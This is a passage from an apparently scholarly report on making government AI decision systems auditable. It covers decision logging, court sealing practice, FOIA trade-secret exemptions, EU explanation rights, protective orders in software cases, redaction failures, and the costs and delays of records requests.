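The contents of the logs matter as much as how long an agency keeps them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether logged details such as the time, model version and stage of processing are enough to reconstruct each event. Existing formats may not capture everything an auditor needs. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision, including its context, its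 logic and any human overrides.

An agency might therefore comply with a logging law and still be unable to explain a decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a basic log may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty without supporting the human oversight that the Act also requires. The problem is greater for systems that combine several steps, such as searching a database and passing the results to a language model. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that a provider could log enough for the Act's purposes and still not know which step determined the result.

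For the fraud model, a useful record would include the data about the claimant, the score, the threshold, the program's version and settings, and the date. It would also include what the caseworker did and why, and the result of any investigation. If the agency kept a working copy of each version, an auditor could run old claims through the version that scored them.

Record-keeping should cover more than the software's operation. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes an approach by Cobbe, Lee and Singh that identifies suitable records to keep at each stage, from commissioning a system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them. In Barcelona, this approach could have preserved the analysts' search terms and their reasons for rejecting candidates.

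More records would also mean more work for agencies and more stored personal data. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that documentation can burden public bodies that are already short of resources. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that rules for keeping and deleting records must also comply with data protection law. An agency could reduce the privacy risk by removing names and limiting who can read the individual records, but deleting them too soon would make later audits impossible.

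People may also change what they write when they expect someone to check it. *Record Sufficiency* cites research in which most respondents who noticed a change from this kind of record-keeping called it positive, but some had seen colleagues alter the timing or content of records, describe events favorably or falsify entries. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about a caseworker's written reasons than about a score the system logged automatically.

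Technical safeguards that make logs harder to alter do not make the decisions fair. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record that would help applicants challenge grant decisions, but acknowledges that the record cannot show that the system avoids discrimination or that human reviewers do their job well.

Agencies could also publish a list, like a court docket, of the system versions they have used, the date of each change and the tests they have run, even if some of the contents had to stay confidential.

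## Sealed and confidential material

Agencies and vendors usually have a good reason to keep part of an AI decision system secret, such as claimants' records, but they often ask to close the whole file. Judges get similar requests to seal court records, and they are supposed to seal only the parts that need secrecy. An audit law could copy this procedure, though judges often fail to follow it.

### How a judge seals part of a file

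A party that wants to keep a document out of the public file must file a motion asking the judge to seal it. Under *LR 5.6*, a rule of the federal district court in Minnesota, the party first files the document under a temporary seal, with its own docket number. At the same time, it must file a redacted public copy or state that the entire document is confidential or that redaction is impractical. Outsiders can therefore tell from the start that a sealed document exists, and can often read part of it.

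The party that wants secrecy, which may not be the party that filed the document, then gives reasons for each document or passage. If a claimant files a vendor's manual, for example, the vendor has to justify sealing it. Instructions from the Northern District of California (2022), the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, require specific facts even for trade secrets. A confidentiality label applied under a protective order isn't enough, since parties can apply it without a judge reading the document. A judge's standing order from the Northern District of California (2026) adds that unexplained references to "competitive harm" almost never justify sealing. Lawyers must highlight the passages they want closed and list them in a table.

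The judge reads the full document in private and weighs the reasons for secrecy against the public's interest. According to a policy brief from Stanford Law School (2026), the party asking for a seal generally has to show a "compelling" interest, not just the "good cause" that supports a protective order. Federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia accept good cause.

Even then, the judge should seal only what the reasons cover. *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings* (Reagan, 2010), a guide for federal judges, describes standard ways to do this. Lawyers use initials for children and give only the last four digits of a Social Security number. They can put the full details on a separate sealed list so the public can still read the main document. A seal can also be temporary. Search-warrant papers, for instance, often need to stay secret only while the investigation continues.

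The judge explains the decision in an order, with findings specific enough for an appeals court to check. Before a judge closes a proceeding, members of the press and public who are present should get notice and a chance to object, according to *Overcoming a presumption of openness* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

Outsiders can also challenge a seal later. In *Doe v. Smith*, a lottery winner had sued his former partner to enforce a nondisclosure agreement, and much of the file was sealed. A Maine newspaper publisher intervened to seek access. The judge decided whether to unseal each sealed docket entry individually and issued a redacted version of the decision while an appeal was still possible.

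### How often judges follow the procedure

*[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) examined dockets from more than 2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011. Judges granted at least 90 percent of motions to seal, and dozens of experienced judges granted every one they received.

The high success rate is hard to attribute to lawyers filing only strong requests because they expect a strict judge. To test that explanation, the researchers read more than 600 orders from cases that are now fairly old. Half did not cite the legal standard for sealing, and most of those that cited a standard used the wrong one, typically the easier test for protective orders. Most orders also sealed entire filings, including whole motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide a case without a trial.

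Engstrom and colleagues blame local court rules that misstate the law, judges who treat sealing as routine paperwork, and the lack of anyone to argue against sealing. In about three-quarters of the requests they identified, the other side neither opposed the request nor expressly joined it, perhaps because it had little to gain from opposing secrecy.

Claims of secrecy can narrow quickly when someone challenges them. In one case, a trial judge let the parties seal 8,000 pages, but on appeal they tried to protect only one page. Another judge sealed articles from The New York Times. Courts have also kept entire cases on secret dockets. Ardia reports that Connecticut's courts opened more than 10,000 such cases after a federal appeals court ruled against the practice.

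These failures could recur in audits of government software, where the agency and the vendor will often both prefer secrecy. Requiring detailed reasons for secrecy won't help much if nobody reads them critically. Some scholars want stronger rules for the courts too. Volokh (2020) proposed a national rule on sealing and unsealing civil records to the committee that drafts the federal rules, and Engstrom (2026) has since sent the committee another proposal.

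### What seals have hidden, and what unsealing released

In 2019 Reuters reviewed 115 of the largest groups of federal lawsuits over defective products from the previous 20 years. It found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of them. In 85 percent of those, the judges had given no explanation.

Engstrom and colleagues describe several of the cases Reuters covered. In West Virginia's first lawsuit against Purdue, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, a state court sealed evidence of the drug's risks while overdose deaths were rising. In lawsuits over the hair-loss drug Propecia, the parties filed clinical-trial data and company correspondence under seal. Courts also blocked public access to General Motors crash-test results showing that modestly stronger car roofs would save lives.

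The Remington Model 700 rifle is the clearest example of the harm that sealing may do. In 2000 a nine-year-old Montana boy, Gus Barber, died when his mother's rifle fired as she released the safety to unload it. Twelve years earlier, another Model 700 had fired unexpectedly in the same state and wounded a boy. The wounded boy's family sued, and the federal court sealed the file, which included evidence that Remington knew about the defect. In 2012 a judge partly granted a request by Gus's father to open it. His father believes Gus might be alive if the file had been public. Nobody can prove that, but the seal clearly kept a warning from other owners.

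Similarly, if a vendor settled a lawsuit over a benefits program with one group of claimants and the judge sealed the evidence of an error, other claimants might lose money to the same error without learning why.

Data on opioid sales became public in 2019, after the federal appeals court in Cincinnati threw out the protective order covering them. The data came from a Drug Enforcement Administration database of opioid shipments from manufacturers and distributors to pharmacies. Local governments had obtained them under that order while suing the drug industry. The Washington Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper had asked for access, while the federal government and the companies warned that release would harm investigations and business interests.

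In July 2019 the trial judge released the figures for 2006 through 2012 but withheld those for the two most recent years, a compromise that reflected how commercial information tends to become less sensitive with age. The released data showed that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills over those seven years, and readers could look up the totals for their own county.

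### When the agency decides first

A document filed in court goes into the public file unless the judge seals it, whereas a document requested under FOIA stays with the agency until the agency decides to release it or a judge orders it to.

If the request covers a vendor's confidential business information, a federal agency generally has to notify the vendor and consider its objections. If the agency rejects them, the vendor can sue to stop the release. If a refused requester sues, the agency usually has to list each item it withheld, with reasons. The agency must also release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. This item-by-item review resembles the judge's work on a sealing motion, but it may happen only after the requester has paid for a lawsuit.

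In a case about food stamps, the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold vendors' information. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received through the program. The department lost in the trial court and chose not to appeal. A grocery trade association then intervened and appealed on its own, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). An industry can therefore keep defending secrecy after the government stops.

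Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm." The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because it did not appear in the statute. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarizes the new test, under which commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

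Three justices disagreed with part of the ruling. Justice Breyer wrote for them that the test should still require genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He objected that the majority's test would let a company and an agency keep records from the public "whenever government and business wish it so."

His objection applies well to AI contracts. A vendor could satisfy both parts of the majority's test by keeping its test reports private and asking the agency for a confidentiality clause. A judge in Northern California would probably refuse to seal the same reports if the vendor offered only a vague claim of competitive harm.

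The exemption still covers only information that an agency obtains from outside the government, so it should not cover error rates the agency calculates from its own decisions. A 2016 amendment also forbids agencies to withhold records unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The amendment did not apply to the newspaper's older request, and courts have disagreed about how much harm agencies must show for commercial information. State laws, which govern many benefits programs, have their own tests for withholding records.

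### The European ruling on claimed secrets

European data protection law does not let a company that claims information is secret decide for itself whether to disclose it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman whose mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

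The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved." Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret and told her little except that it had given certain personal data equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision. An Austrian court ruled in her favor in 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to make the company disclose anything more.

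When she challenged that refusal, a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she would need. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check the information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. That list would have raised questions about other people's privacy.

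The EU judges held that the woman had a right to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the company had actually used her data, but they did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula alone would not be a sufficient explanation. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or the data protection regulator, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

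The ruling helps people affected by automated decisions, not outside auditors, so a newspaper could not use it to request the formula. Its procedure would still suit an audit law because someone independent reads the material before deciding whether the secrecy claim is valid. Under *Argus Leader*, by contrast, confidentiality depends largely on whether the owner customarily keeps the information private.

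Under this procedure, the woman may have to argue about material she can't see, and a regulator without technical staff could accept a doubtful claim. The EU's trade-secrets directive offers a partial solution in lawsuits over stolen secrets. It lets judges limit access to confidential documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Judges can also publish their decisions with the secrets removed. An audit law could adopt both measures.

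### Protective orders in three software disputes

An expert who is allowed to see the code may still be unable to check it. In the Houston teachers' lawsuit, a protective order kept the vendor's code secret from the public. The teachers' expert had far more access to it than an individual teacher could get, yet could not reproduce the scores. The judge reported this in a public court opinion and treated it as evidence that teachers had no meaningful way to challenge their ratings. The school district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify.

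The conditions of access can also make an examination impractical. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City, the prosecution relied on the DNA software TrueAllele, and the defense asked for its source code. According to the 2021 ruling, the vendor offered an inspection in which the expert could take only handwritten notes and would be liable for $1 million for disclosing the vendor's secrets. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, and its developer estimated that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years.

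The appeals court reversed the trial judge's refusal to order disclosure on better terms. An expert can test a program much faster than the developer estimated by running it and concentrating on the parts that matter, but only if the protective order allows the expert to use suitable tools.

Two disputes over Dräger breathalyzers differed in what the public could learn from them. In New Jersey, experts for both sides examined the code of an older model and found a programming error that could distort the reported result when a test needed a third breath sample. The state's highest court described the error in its 2008 decision, *State v. Chun*, and required a correction. In Washington State, the experts who received the cease-and-desist letter in 2017 had examined a newer model for defense lawyers. They wrote in a preliminary report that the machine could give wrong results, but they stopped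 distributing the report after the company objected.

The protective order in Washington is an example of what Bloch-Wehba calls "atomized disclosure." But the New Jersey case shows that code can stay confidential while its faults become public. An order for an AI audit should therefore specify in advance which findings the auditor may publish, and should have a judge, not the vendor, settle disputes about the wording.

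### Failed redactions and stolen files

Redaction lets an agency release most of a document, but agencies often do it badly. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, sent information requests about redaction to 44 British public bodies. Half replied that they held no formal redaction policy. Chen also lists several causes of failed redactions elsewhere, including hidden data in electronic files, ineffective PDF tools and marks made with an ordinary pen. In one example, the European Commission published its vaccine contract with AstraZeneca in 2021 with passages blacked out, but readers recovered some of them from the PDF's bookmarks.

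Properly deleting the text prevents that mistake but may still leave clues. Chen cites a tool that identified the type of information removed, such as a name or a date, with 98.5 percent accuracy. Identifying the type is much less serious than recovering the information, but in a benefits file, the surrounding details might be enough for a neighbor to recognize the claimant.

Software that finds sensitive text can miss a lot of it. Developers report that such tools catch as much as 98 percent, but Chen cites a study in real clinical settings where they caught only 67 percent. Other researchers found that tools for masking personal data missed names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people more often. An agency that relied on these tools to redact claimants' records could expose some groups more than others, so staff would need to check the results.

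Hacking, like faulty redaction, can expose sealed records. In August 2025 the federal judiciary disclosed "escalated cyberattacks" on its electronic filing system. Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) reported that hackers had access for several years and searched specifically for sealed records. They used stolen passwords or other credentials and a flaw in an outdated server. Investigators found evidence that the hackers worked for the Russian government.

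Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) reports that the targets included cases about espionage, fraud and money laundering. These reports do not say that the hackers took any vendor's source code. But the U.S. Courts' announcement, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), acknowledges that sealed filings can include proprietary information, so a vendor's secrets could have been at risk.

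Some courts began to accept the most sensitive documents only on paper. By late September, more than 20 had announced that lawyers could still submit sealed documents electronically, but nobody would be able to open them in the filing system, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). The courts have also moved up a replacement system by two to three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026). The U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) puts the cost at $700 million to $800 million over six years.

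Sealing a record does not protect it from people who ignore court orders. Spain's government argued that publishing BOSCO's code would help attackers, but collecting secrets in one place also attracts them. An auditor can reduce this risk by examining code and records where the agency already keeps them, as researchers do in secure research rooms, so that no extra copy goes into a court file. Sealing fewer documents also helps, because staff have less to guard.

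### A vendor asks to seal a benefits model

Suppose the housing program from the earlier examples uses a machine-learning model. A tenants' group sues the agency and files the vendor's technical documents and data with a motion for summary judgment. The vendor asks the judge to seal everything. Suppose also that a law lets accredited auditors see sealed material if they keep it confidential. A reasonable order might divide the file like this:

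| Material | What the public sees | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A description and the lines containing the error | All of it |
| Model weights | Nothing | The weights and a working copy of the model |
| Training data | Totals by year and group | Individual records without names or addresses |
| Input list | The list, with any justified redactions | The complete list |
| Threshold | Past thresholds, but not the current one | Past and current thresholds |
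| Validation report | The report with short redactions | The complete report |
| Error rates by group | The rates, with very small groups combined | The rates and the underlying counts |

The tenants' case depends on the lines of source code that mistakenly count the same missed rent payment twice, so the judge unseals them. The rest includes general-purpose software that the vendor sells to other customers and that is irrelevant to the ruling. Publishing it could help a competitor without telling tenants much about their benefits. But the auditor needs all the code to check whether the error affects other calculations.

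The judge closes the weights to the public because anyone who had them could build a copy of the model. A competitor could sell that copy, and a dishonest claimant could try different answers on it until the score fell. Someone with the weights can sometimes also extract personal data from them. The auditor also gets a working copy of the model to test how it treats different claimants.

The training data consist of real people's benefit records, so privacy is a much stronger reason to keep them secret than the vendor's commercial interest. Names and addresses stay withheld even from the auditor, who can study the model without them. The public should still be able to see where the records came from, which years they cover and how many people from each group they include.

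The vendor has a weak case for hiding the input list. Claimants already supply many of these facts on the application form, and they cannot correct a mistake in an input if they don't know the program uses it. If the agency shows that publishing one fraud check would make it useless, the judge could redact that check and leave the other inputs public.

Whether to redact the threshold is a closer decision. Knowing that the program flags scores above 70 helps a dishonest claimant only if they can estimate their own score, which is difficult while the weights are secret. If the agency shows that some claimants can estimate their scores, the judge could redact the current threshold and release it once the agency has changed it. For a program that only calculates benefits from fixed facts, the threshold should be public from the start.

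The validation report describes how the vendor tested the model. The judge redacts the current threshold, some excerpts of confidential code and the names of the vendor's other customers. The date, the model version, the number of test cases, the method and the results stay public because readers need them to assess whether the test was sound.

The error rates should be the easiest item to disclose. An embarrassing result is not a trade secret, even if the vendor says that competitors will quote the high rate for single parents. Privacy is the only good reason to redact the rates, and the agency can protect people in very small groups with the same checks that secure research rooms use.

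A newspaper that requested the same file under FOIA might get much less. If the vendor kept its validation report private and the agency promised confidentiality, the agency could rely on *Argus Leader* to withhold the report, subject to the dispute over foreseeable harm. Error rates that the agency calculated itself should still be available.

In the European Union, a claimant with a score of 74 could ask for an explanation if the score led to an automated decision that the GDPR covers. The agency might have to say that the program counted a missed rent payment and that the score would have been 64 without it. If the vendor objected that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator would examine the objection and decide what the claimant could see.

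## Whether authorities comply, and what access costs

Someone who requests public records depends on the agency to search for them and may have to pay whatever it charges. A right to examine AI decision systems would be worth little to auditors if agencies usually ignored requests or charged more than auditors could afford.

### Forty-two requests about six programs

In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested American records laws on government software by sending 42 requests to public bodies in 23 states about six predictive programs. The programs included the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants before trial, products that forecast where crime will happen, and tools that estimate a child's risk of abuse or neglect. They wanted to learn what policy choices each program contained, whether it worked, and whether it treated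 people fairly.

Almost none of the responses to the records requests contained enough information to judge the systems. The main exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which disclosed the factors and weights in its child-protection model and explained how its designers had developed it. Some courts replied that the records law did not apply to them. Other public bodies cited confidentiality agreements or a vendor's trade secrets, and many had little useful material to release.

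Brauneis and Goodman thought that public bodies accepted trade-secret claims too readily, but they saw missing records as a bigger obstacle. Agencies had often not written down what they wanted a program to achieve or whether it did so, and had not required vendors to explain how they built it.

They also concluded that outsiders can usually learn what they need without seeing the code. They listed eight kinds of information that agencies should record and disclose, including the program's goal, the data its designers used or deliberately left out, and the results of any validation.

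The study covered widely used and well-reviewed programs, so lesser-known ones may be even harder to examine. But it tested only requests, and a requester who sued might have obtained more.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on a similar scale. The nearest later work on technology, *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), is a legal analysis of access to records about license plate readers, gunshot detectors and similar equipment. It found that officials regularly rely on exemptions, often law enforcement exemptions, even in states that define public records broadly.

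Research on records requests in general suggests that compliance varies widely. Peters cites an analysis of 32 audits of state records laws, in which agencies improperly denied access 41 percent of the time. He also cites a study of more than 50,000 requests to state agencies between 2010 and 2018, in which compliance ranged from 10 percent in Alabama to 65 percent in Washington and Idaho.

Stricter laws may explain only part of that range. Selin and Butcher (2024) studied how 248 state agencies handled the same request and found that an agency's function, policy mission and leadership also influenced what it disclosed. Two agencies in one state that buy the same scoring program could therefore respond differently to the same auditor.

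### Why requests often miss the vendor

Bloch-Wehba is more pessimistic about records requests in her 2021 Knight Institute essay, *Transparency's AI Problem*, than in her earlier article. She argued in the article that existing law covers more government software than agencies admit, but in the essay she emphasizes that these laws do not directly bind the companies that make the software.

Bloch-Wehba gives an example from outside AI. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of FOIA requests. But a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin had the main responsibility for the shuttle, and requesters could not get the venture's records because they belonged to a private contractor. Agencies also depend on contractors for AI. One study she cites found that nearly half of 157 federal uses of AI came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private companies.

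Requests work better when the agency built the program itself. Bloch-Wehba mentions a case in which public-interest groups used FOIA to obtain a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on to set policy on greenhouse gas emissions. When an agency licenses software, it may not control the code, and the vendor can invoke the trade-secret exemption.

FOIA's openness to everyone also gives vendors a reason to resist disclosure, because code released to a researcher becomes available to competitors too. This could be an argument for vetted access, but Bloch-Wehba objects to leaving the information with auditors who can't share it, because she wants the public to decide whether a government should use a system at all. For instance, people whom the police scan with facial recognition may want the police to stop using it, even if each match were accurately explained.

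Records requests usually come too late. By the time someone learns of a program and asks about it, the agency has often signed the contract and started using the program to make decisions. Bloch-Wehba therefore proposes that governments set disclosure terms before they buy a system.

She concedes that most people could make little use of the material she wants published, but argues that disclosure would create a "market for expertise" in which journalists and campaign groups analyze the material for everyone else. The investigations by ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports support her argument, although those teams spent far more time and money than most requesters can.

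### Spain after the Supreme Court ruling

Requesters in Spain still struggle to get documents despite a favorable precedent, the 2025 BOSCO ruling. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had not heeded between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. Hundreds of other cases had gone to court.

The Consejo de Transparencia, the council that reviews refusals, reports that it resolved 1,530 complaints about state bodies in 2024. It admitted 95.6 percent of them and decided 64.5 percent of those at least partly in the requester's favor, or roughly 940 decisions. The count of disobeyed rulings for central government is small compared with that total, so central government probably obeys most rulings. Civio's count for regional and local authorities is almost three times as high, but without a similar total it doesn't show how often those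 authorities disobey.

Any such count also depends on how officials record compliance. For regional and local rulings, the Consejo de Transparencia lists a decision as fulfilled when the authority reports that it has complied. An authority could report a partial release as full compliance, or release everything and forget to tell the council.

Delays can be long even after a requester wins. Praza Pública's *Por que tarda o tren ou como se protexe o patrimonio* (2026) describes waits of two and three years for documents from the Spanish and Galician governments, despite favorable rulings. Civio spent more than a year asking 22 ministries who advised them. Only four supplied a full list, and some cited national security. An agency that resists releasing a list of names this strongly is unlikely to release a scoring model quickly.

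Galicia's regional government, the Xunta, has refused Civio's request for the model behind an AI system it uses to connect unemployed people with job offers. The region's transparency commission sided with the Xunta, and Civio has appealed to Galicia's high court. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (September 21, 2026), the Xunta and the commission argue that disclosure would cost them their "return on investment." They also cite unspecified security problems.

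After BOSCO, the cost argument looks weak unless a private vendor owns the model. On security, the Supreme Court accepted that disclosure increased the risk but objected that nobody had weighed it against the public interest, so Civio slightly overstates the ruling when it says the court dismissed the security argument. The government would have to describe the risk before anyone could weigh it.

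The commission's role also shows why a review body's independence matters. For a decade it was attached to the regional ombudsman, and it ruled in favor of transparency despite obstacles from the Galician government. Praza Pública's *Mortes en residencias, incendios, Angrois* (2025) reports that the government then moved it to an advisory council and made its membership less diverse. The move does not prove that the old commission would have decided Civio's request differently.

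Galicia's high court has also limited which bodies have to answer requests. In November 2026 it upheld a refusal by Impulsa Galicia, a company partly owned by the Xunta, to give a trade union information about an Altri project. The court held that the transparency law's obligations did not apply to Impulsa Galicia, according to elDiario.es' *El TSXG avala que Impulsa Galicia deniegue a la CIG la información* (2026). A government that ran its AI systems through a similar company might be able to avoid requests about them.

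Civio plans to find out how other authorities respond to the BOSCO ruling. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a project, funded by a €25,000 grant, in which Civio will file new requests citing the ruling and record the arguments agencies use to resist. Its priorities include algorithms in social security and public employment services. Civio will then choose two or three cases to take to court. The project should provide better evidence than the Galician case alone, although the sample won't be representative because Civio is choosing its targets.

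New legislation could also narrow the precedent. *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria*, published by El Derecho, describes a bill that would have strengthened the secrecy of the tax authority's algorithms. The bill lapsed because of a general election, but another government could revive it.

### What court files cost

Court files are faster to get than agency records because anyone with a PACER account can download most federal filings immediately. Since 2012 PACER has charged ten cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. Judges' opinions are free, and the courts waive the fees for anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter.

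These prices suit someone following one lawsuit, but an audit may need thousands of files. Suppose a researcher wants to check how judges use risk scores in 5,000 cases, and needs a ten-page docket and two 20-page filings from each. At $5 per case, the records would cost $25,000. The courts would waive the fee for a single case if the researcher bought nothing else that quarter. The study of sealing by Engstrom and colleagues used dockets from more than 2 million cases, which would cost more than $200,000 at PACER's standard price even if each docket were one page long. The $3 limit does not cover search results, so a researcher may pay extra to find the right cases.

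Three nonprofit groups challenged PACER fees in 2016, in *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States*. Congress had allowed the courts to charge only what they needed to provide electronic access, but the judiciary had spent some of the money on other things, such as courtroom technology. A trial judge ruled in 2018 that some of this spending was unlawful, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2020. The government agreed to a $125 million settlement, which a judge approved in March 2024. It gave past users refunds but did not make PACER free.

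The browser extension RECAP helps people avoid some of PACER's fees. It saves a copy of each document a user buys from PACER and adds it to a public archive, where others can download it for free. Researchers at Princeton launched RECAP in 2009, and Free Law Project now runs it.

The RECAP archive works well for famous cases because many people have bought the filings. It is less reliable for an audit, which usually needs either every case or a random sample. An auditor who used only RECAP might overestimate how often defendants challenge risk scores, since lawyers and reporters are more likely to buy files from disputed cases. To correct for this, the auditor would have to buy the missing files.

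PACER has no general service for downloading files in bulk. Academic researchers can ask the courts to waive the fees for a defined project, but the courts can refuse, and the exemption restricts what researchers may do with the files. In 2008 the programmer Aaron Swartz used a trial of free access at public libraries to download almost 20 million pages, and the government suspended the trial.

Carl Malamud, who campaigns for free access to government documents, later searched those files for Social Security numbers and other private details that lawyers should have removed, and alerted the courts. No one could have found the extent of the problem by reading a few cases. But someone with bad intentions could have run the same search, so releasing many claim records at once would need stronger privacy checks than releasing a single file.

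### Agency fees and lawsuits against requesters

Agencies' charges are much less predictable than PACER's. When a newspaper asked local governments near Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, for records of payments to settle lawsuits, many towns charged little or nothing. Horry County asked for $75,500 and did not fully explain why. Peters also describes a reporter's request to the Michigan State Police for data on crashes involving self-driving vehicles. The agency claimed that each line of its dataset was a separate record with its own copying fee, and estimated the total at $485,645.24.

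The Michigan estimate is extreme, but it is especially relevant to auditors because outcome data may have a line for every claimant. If the housing agency charged even 25 cents a line, the records of 100,000 claims would cost $25,000, although copying the file takes about the same effort whether it has ten lines or 100,000. An audit law could prevent such charges by limiting fees to the actual cost of extracting the data and removing private details.

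Some agencies have sued people who requested records. In 2015 Harry Scheeler asked a New Jersey township for surveillance footage of two government buildings. Several weeks later the township sued him, asking the court to excuse it from responding and to make him pay its legal fees. It refused to withdraw the suit even after he narrowed his request.

The judge dismissed the township's case, holding that only the requester could sue under New Jersey's records law, and later ordered the township to pay Scheeler more than $40,000 in legal fees and costs. Michigan State University also sued ESPN over police reports about a sexual assault investigation, and the city of Billings sued a Montana newspaper that had asked for landfill records. Both the university and the city lost.

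Officials usually defend these suits against requesters as a quick way to settle what the law requires. That argument has some merit when the agency has no legal alternative. For example, when Kentucky's attorney general told the University of Kentucky to release records to its student newspaper, the university sued the newspaper because that was the only way to appeal the decision. But the requester still has to hire a lawyer or risk losing by default. A legislature could avoid this by letting agencies sue the review body instead.

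Peters traces such suits back at least 27 years before his 2021 article and thinks they became more common in the decade before it. He describes individual cases and doesn't estimate how many requests lead to a suit, so the risk to any one auditor may be small. That risk could still deter a small campaign group or a freelance journalist with no legal budget.

### Deadlines, penalties and publication by default

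In a 2017 survey of journalists, lawyers and open-government advocates, cited in *Open and Shut 2023* (2023), 73.9 percent called delays in answering records requests very or extremely problematic. Delay is particularly harmful to software audits because the agency may have replaced the program or deleted its logs by the time it answers.

A legal deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. Despite FOIA's deadline, pending FOIA lawsuits rose from 702 at the end of 2016 to 1,448 at the end of 2019, and those pending for two years or more rose from 138 to 330. Peters suggests that more people may be suing because agencies never answered them, and that agencies can then use motions and appeals to delay further. The federal government reported spending $40.7 million defending these lawsuits in 2017.

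In Spain, some authorities have supplied information only after the requester complained to the Consejo de Transparencia, the transparency council, which includes these cases among its favorable decisions. The council received 2,767 complaints in 2025, 40 percent more than in 2024, and complaints in May 2026 were 80 percent higher than a year earlier. This growing workload could slow its reviews.

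Chile has better figures on deadlines. In 2024, 474 public bodies answered 11,214 requests late, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Fiscalización de Transparencia* (2025). Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Cifras de Transparencia del primer semestre del 2024* (2024) reports that people sent 153,304 requests through the government's online portal in the first half of that year. If the second half was similar, late answers were less than 4 percent of the total. Most of these requests were probably much simpler than a request for a risk model and its test results. An answer on time can also still be a refusal.

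Chile's transparency council has also opened more proceedings against public bodies for breaking the law, from 29 in 2021 to 208 in 2024 and 266 in the first seven months of 2025, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT incrementa investigaciones sumarias en servicios del Estado* (2025). The increase shows that a regulator can pursue violations regularly, but it doesn't show that agencies became more open as a result. More proceedings could mean stricter enforcement, more violations or both.

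American penalties are weaker in practice. Peters cites research that officials rarely or only sporadically enforce them. Courts can make an agency pay a successful requester's legal fees, as in Scheeler's case, but taxpayers fund those payments, and the official who refused the request may lose nothing. Civio likewise blames Spain's unheeded rulings on the absence of consequences.

If agencies published information by default, auditors would depend less on requests. Bloch-Wehba points to a Washington State law of April 2020 that requires agencies to prepare an "accountability report" before they buy or use facial recognition. The public can comment on the report, and the agency must hold at least three community meetings before finalizing it. She also proposes changing government purchasing rules so that agencies must consider whether a bidder relies on trade secrecy. Agencies could also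 require vendors to share information about how their systems work, and they would have the most bargaining power to do this before signing the contract.

Agencies can fail to publish information just as they can fail to answer requests. New York City's 2017 task force on automated decisions made little progress because the city would not disclose which systems it used, and the Dutch algorithm register left out most of the AI systems that auditors had counted. Enforcing a duty to publish therefore requires a body that can search for missing systems and penalize agencies that leave them out. Civio and its allies are campaigning for a mandatory national register in Spain.

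Agencies would also need test results to publish. Bloch-Wehba discusses a proposal by the legal scholars David Engstrom and Daniel Ho to have people also decide a random sample of the cases the software decides, and then compare the decisions. The housing agency could publish that comparison every year. But Bloch-Wehba warns that an agency convinced its software saves money may not look closely for evidence against it, and that many state and local agencies lack the staff to do the comparison well.

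## What laws requiring AI audits or audit access have produced

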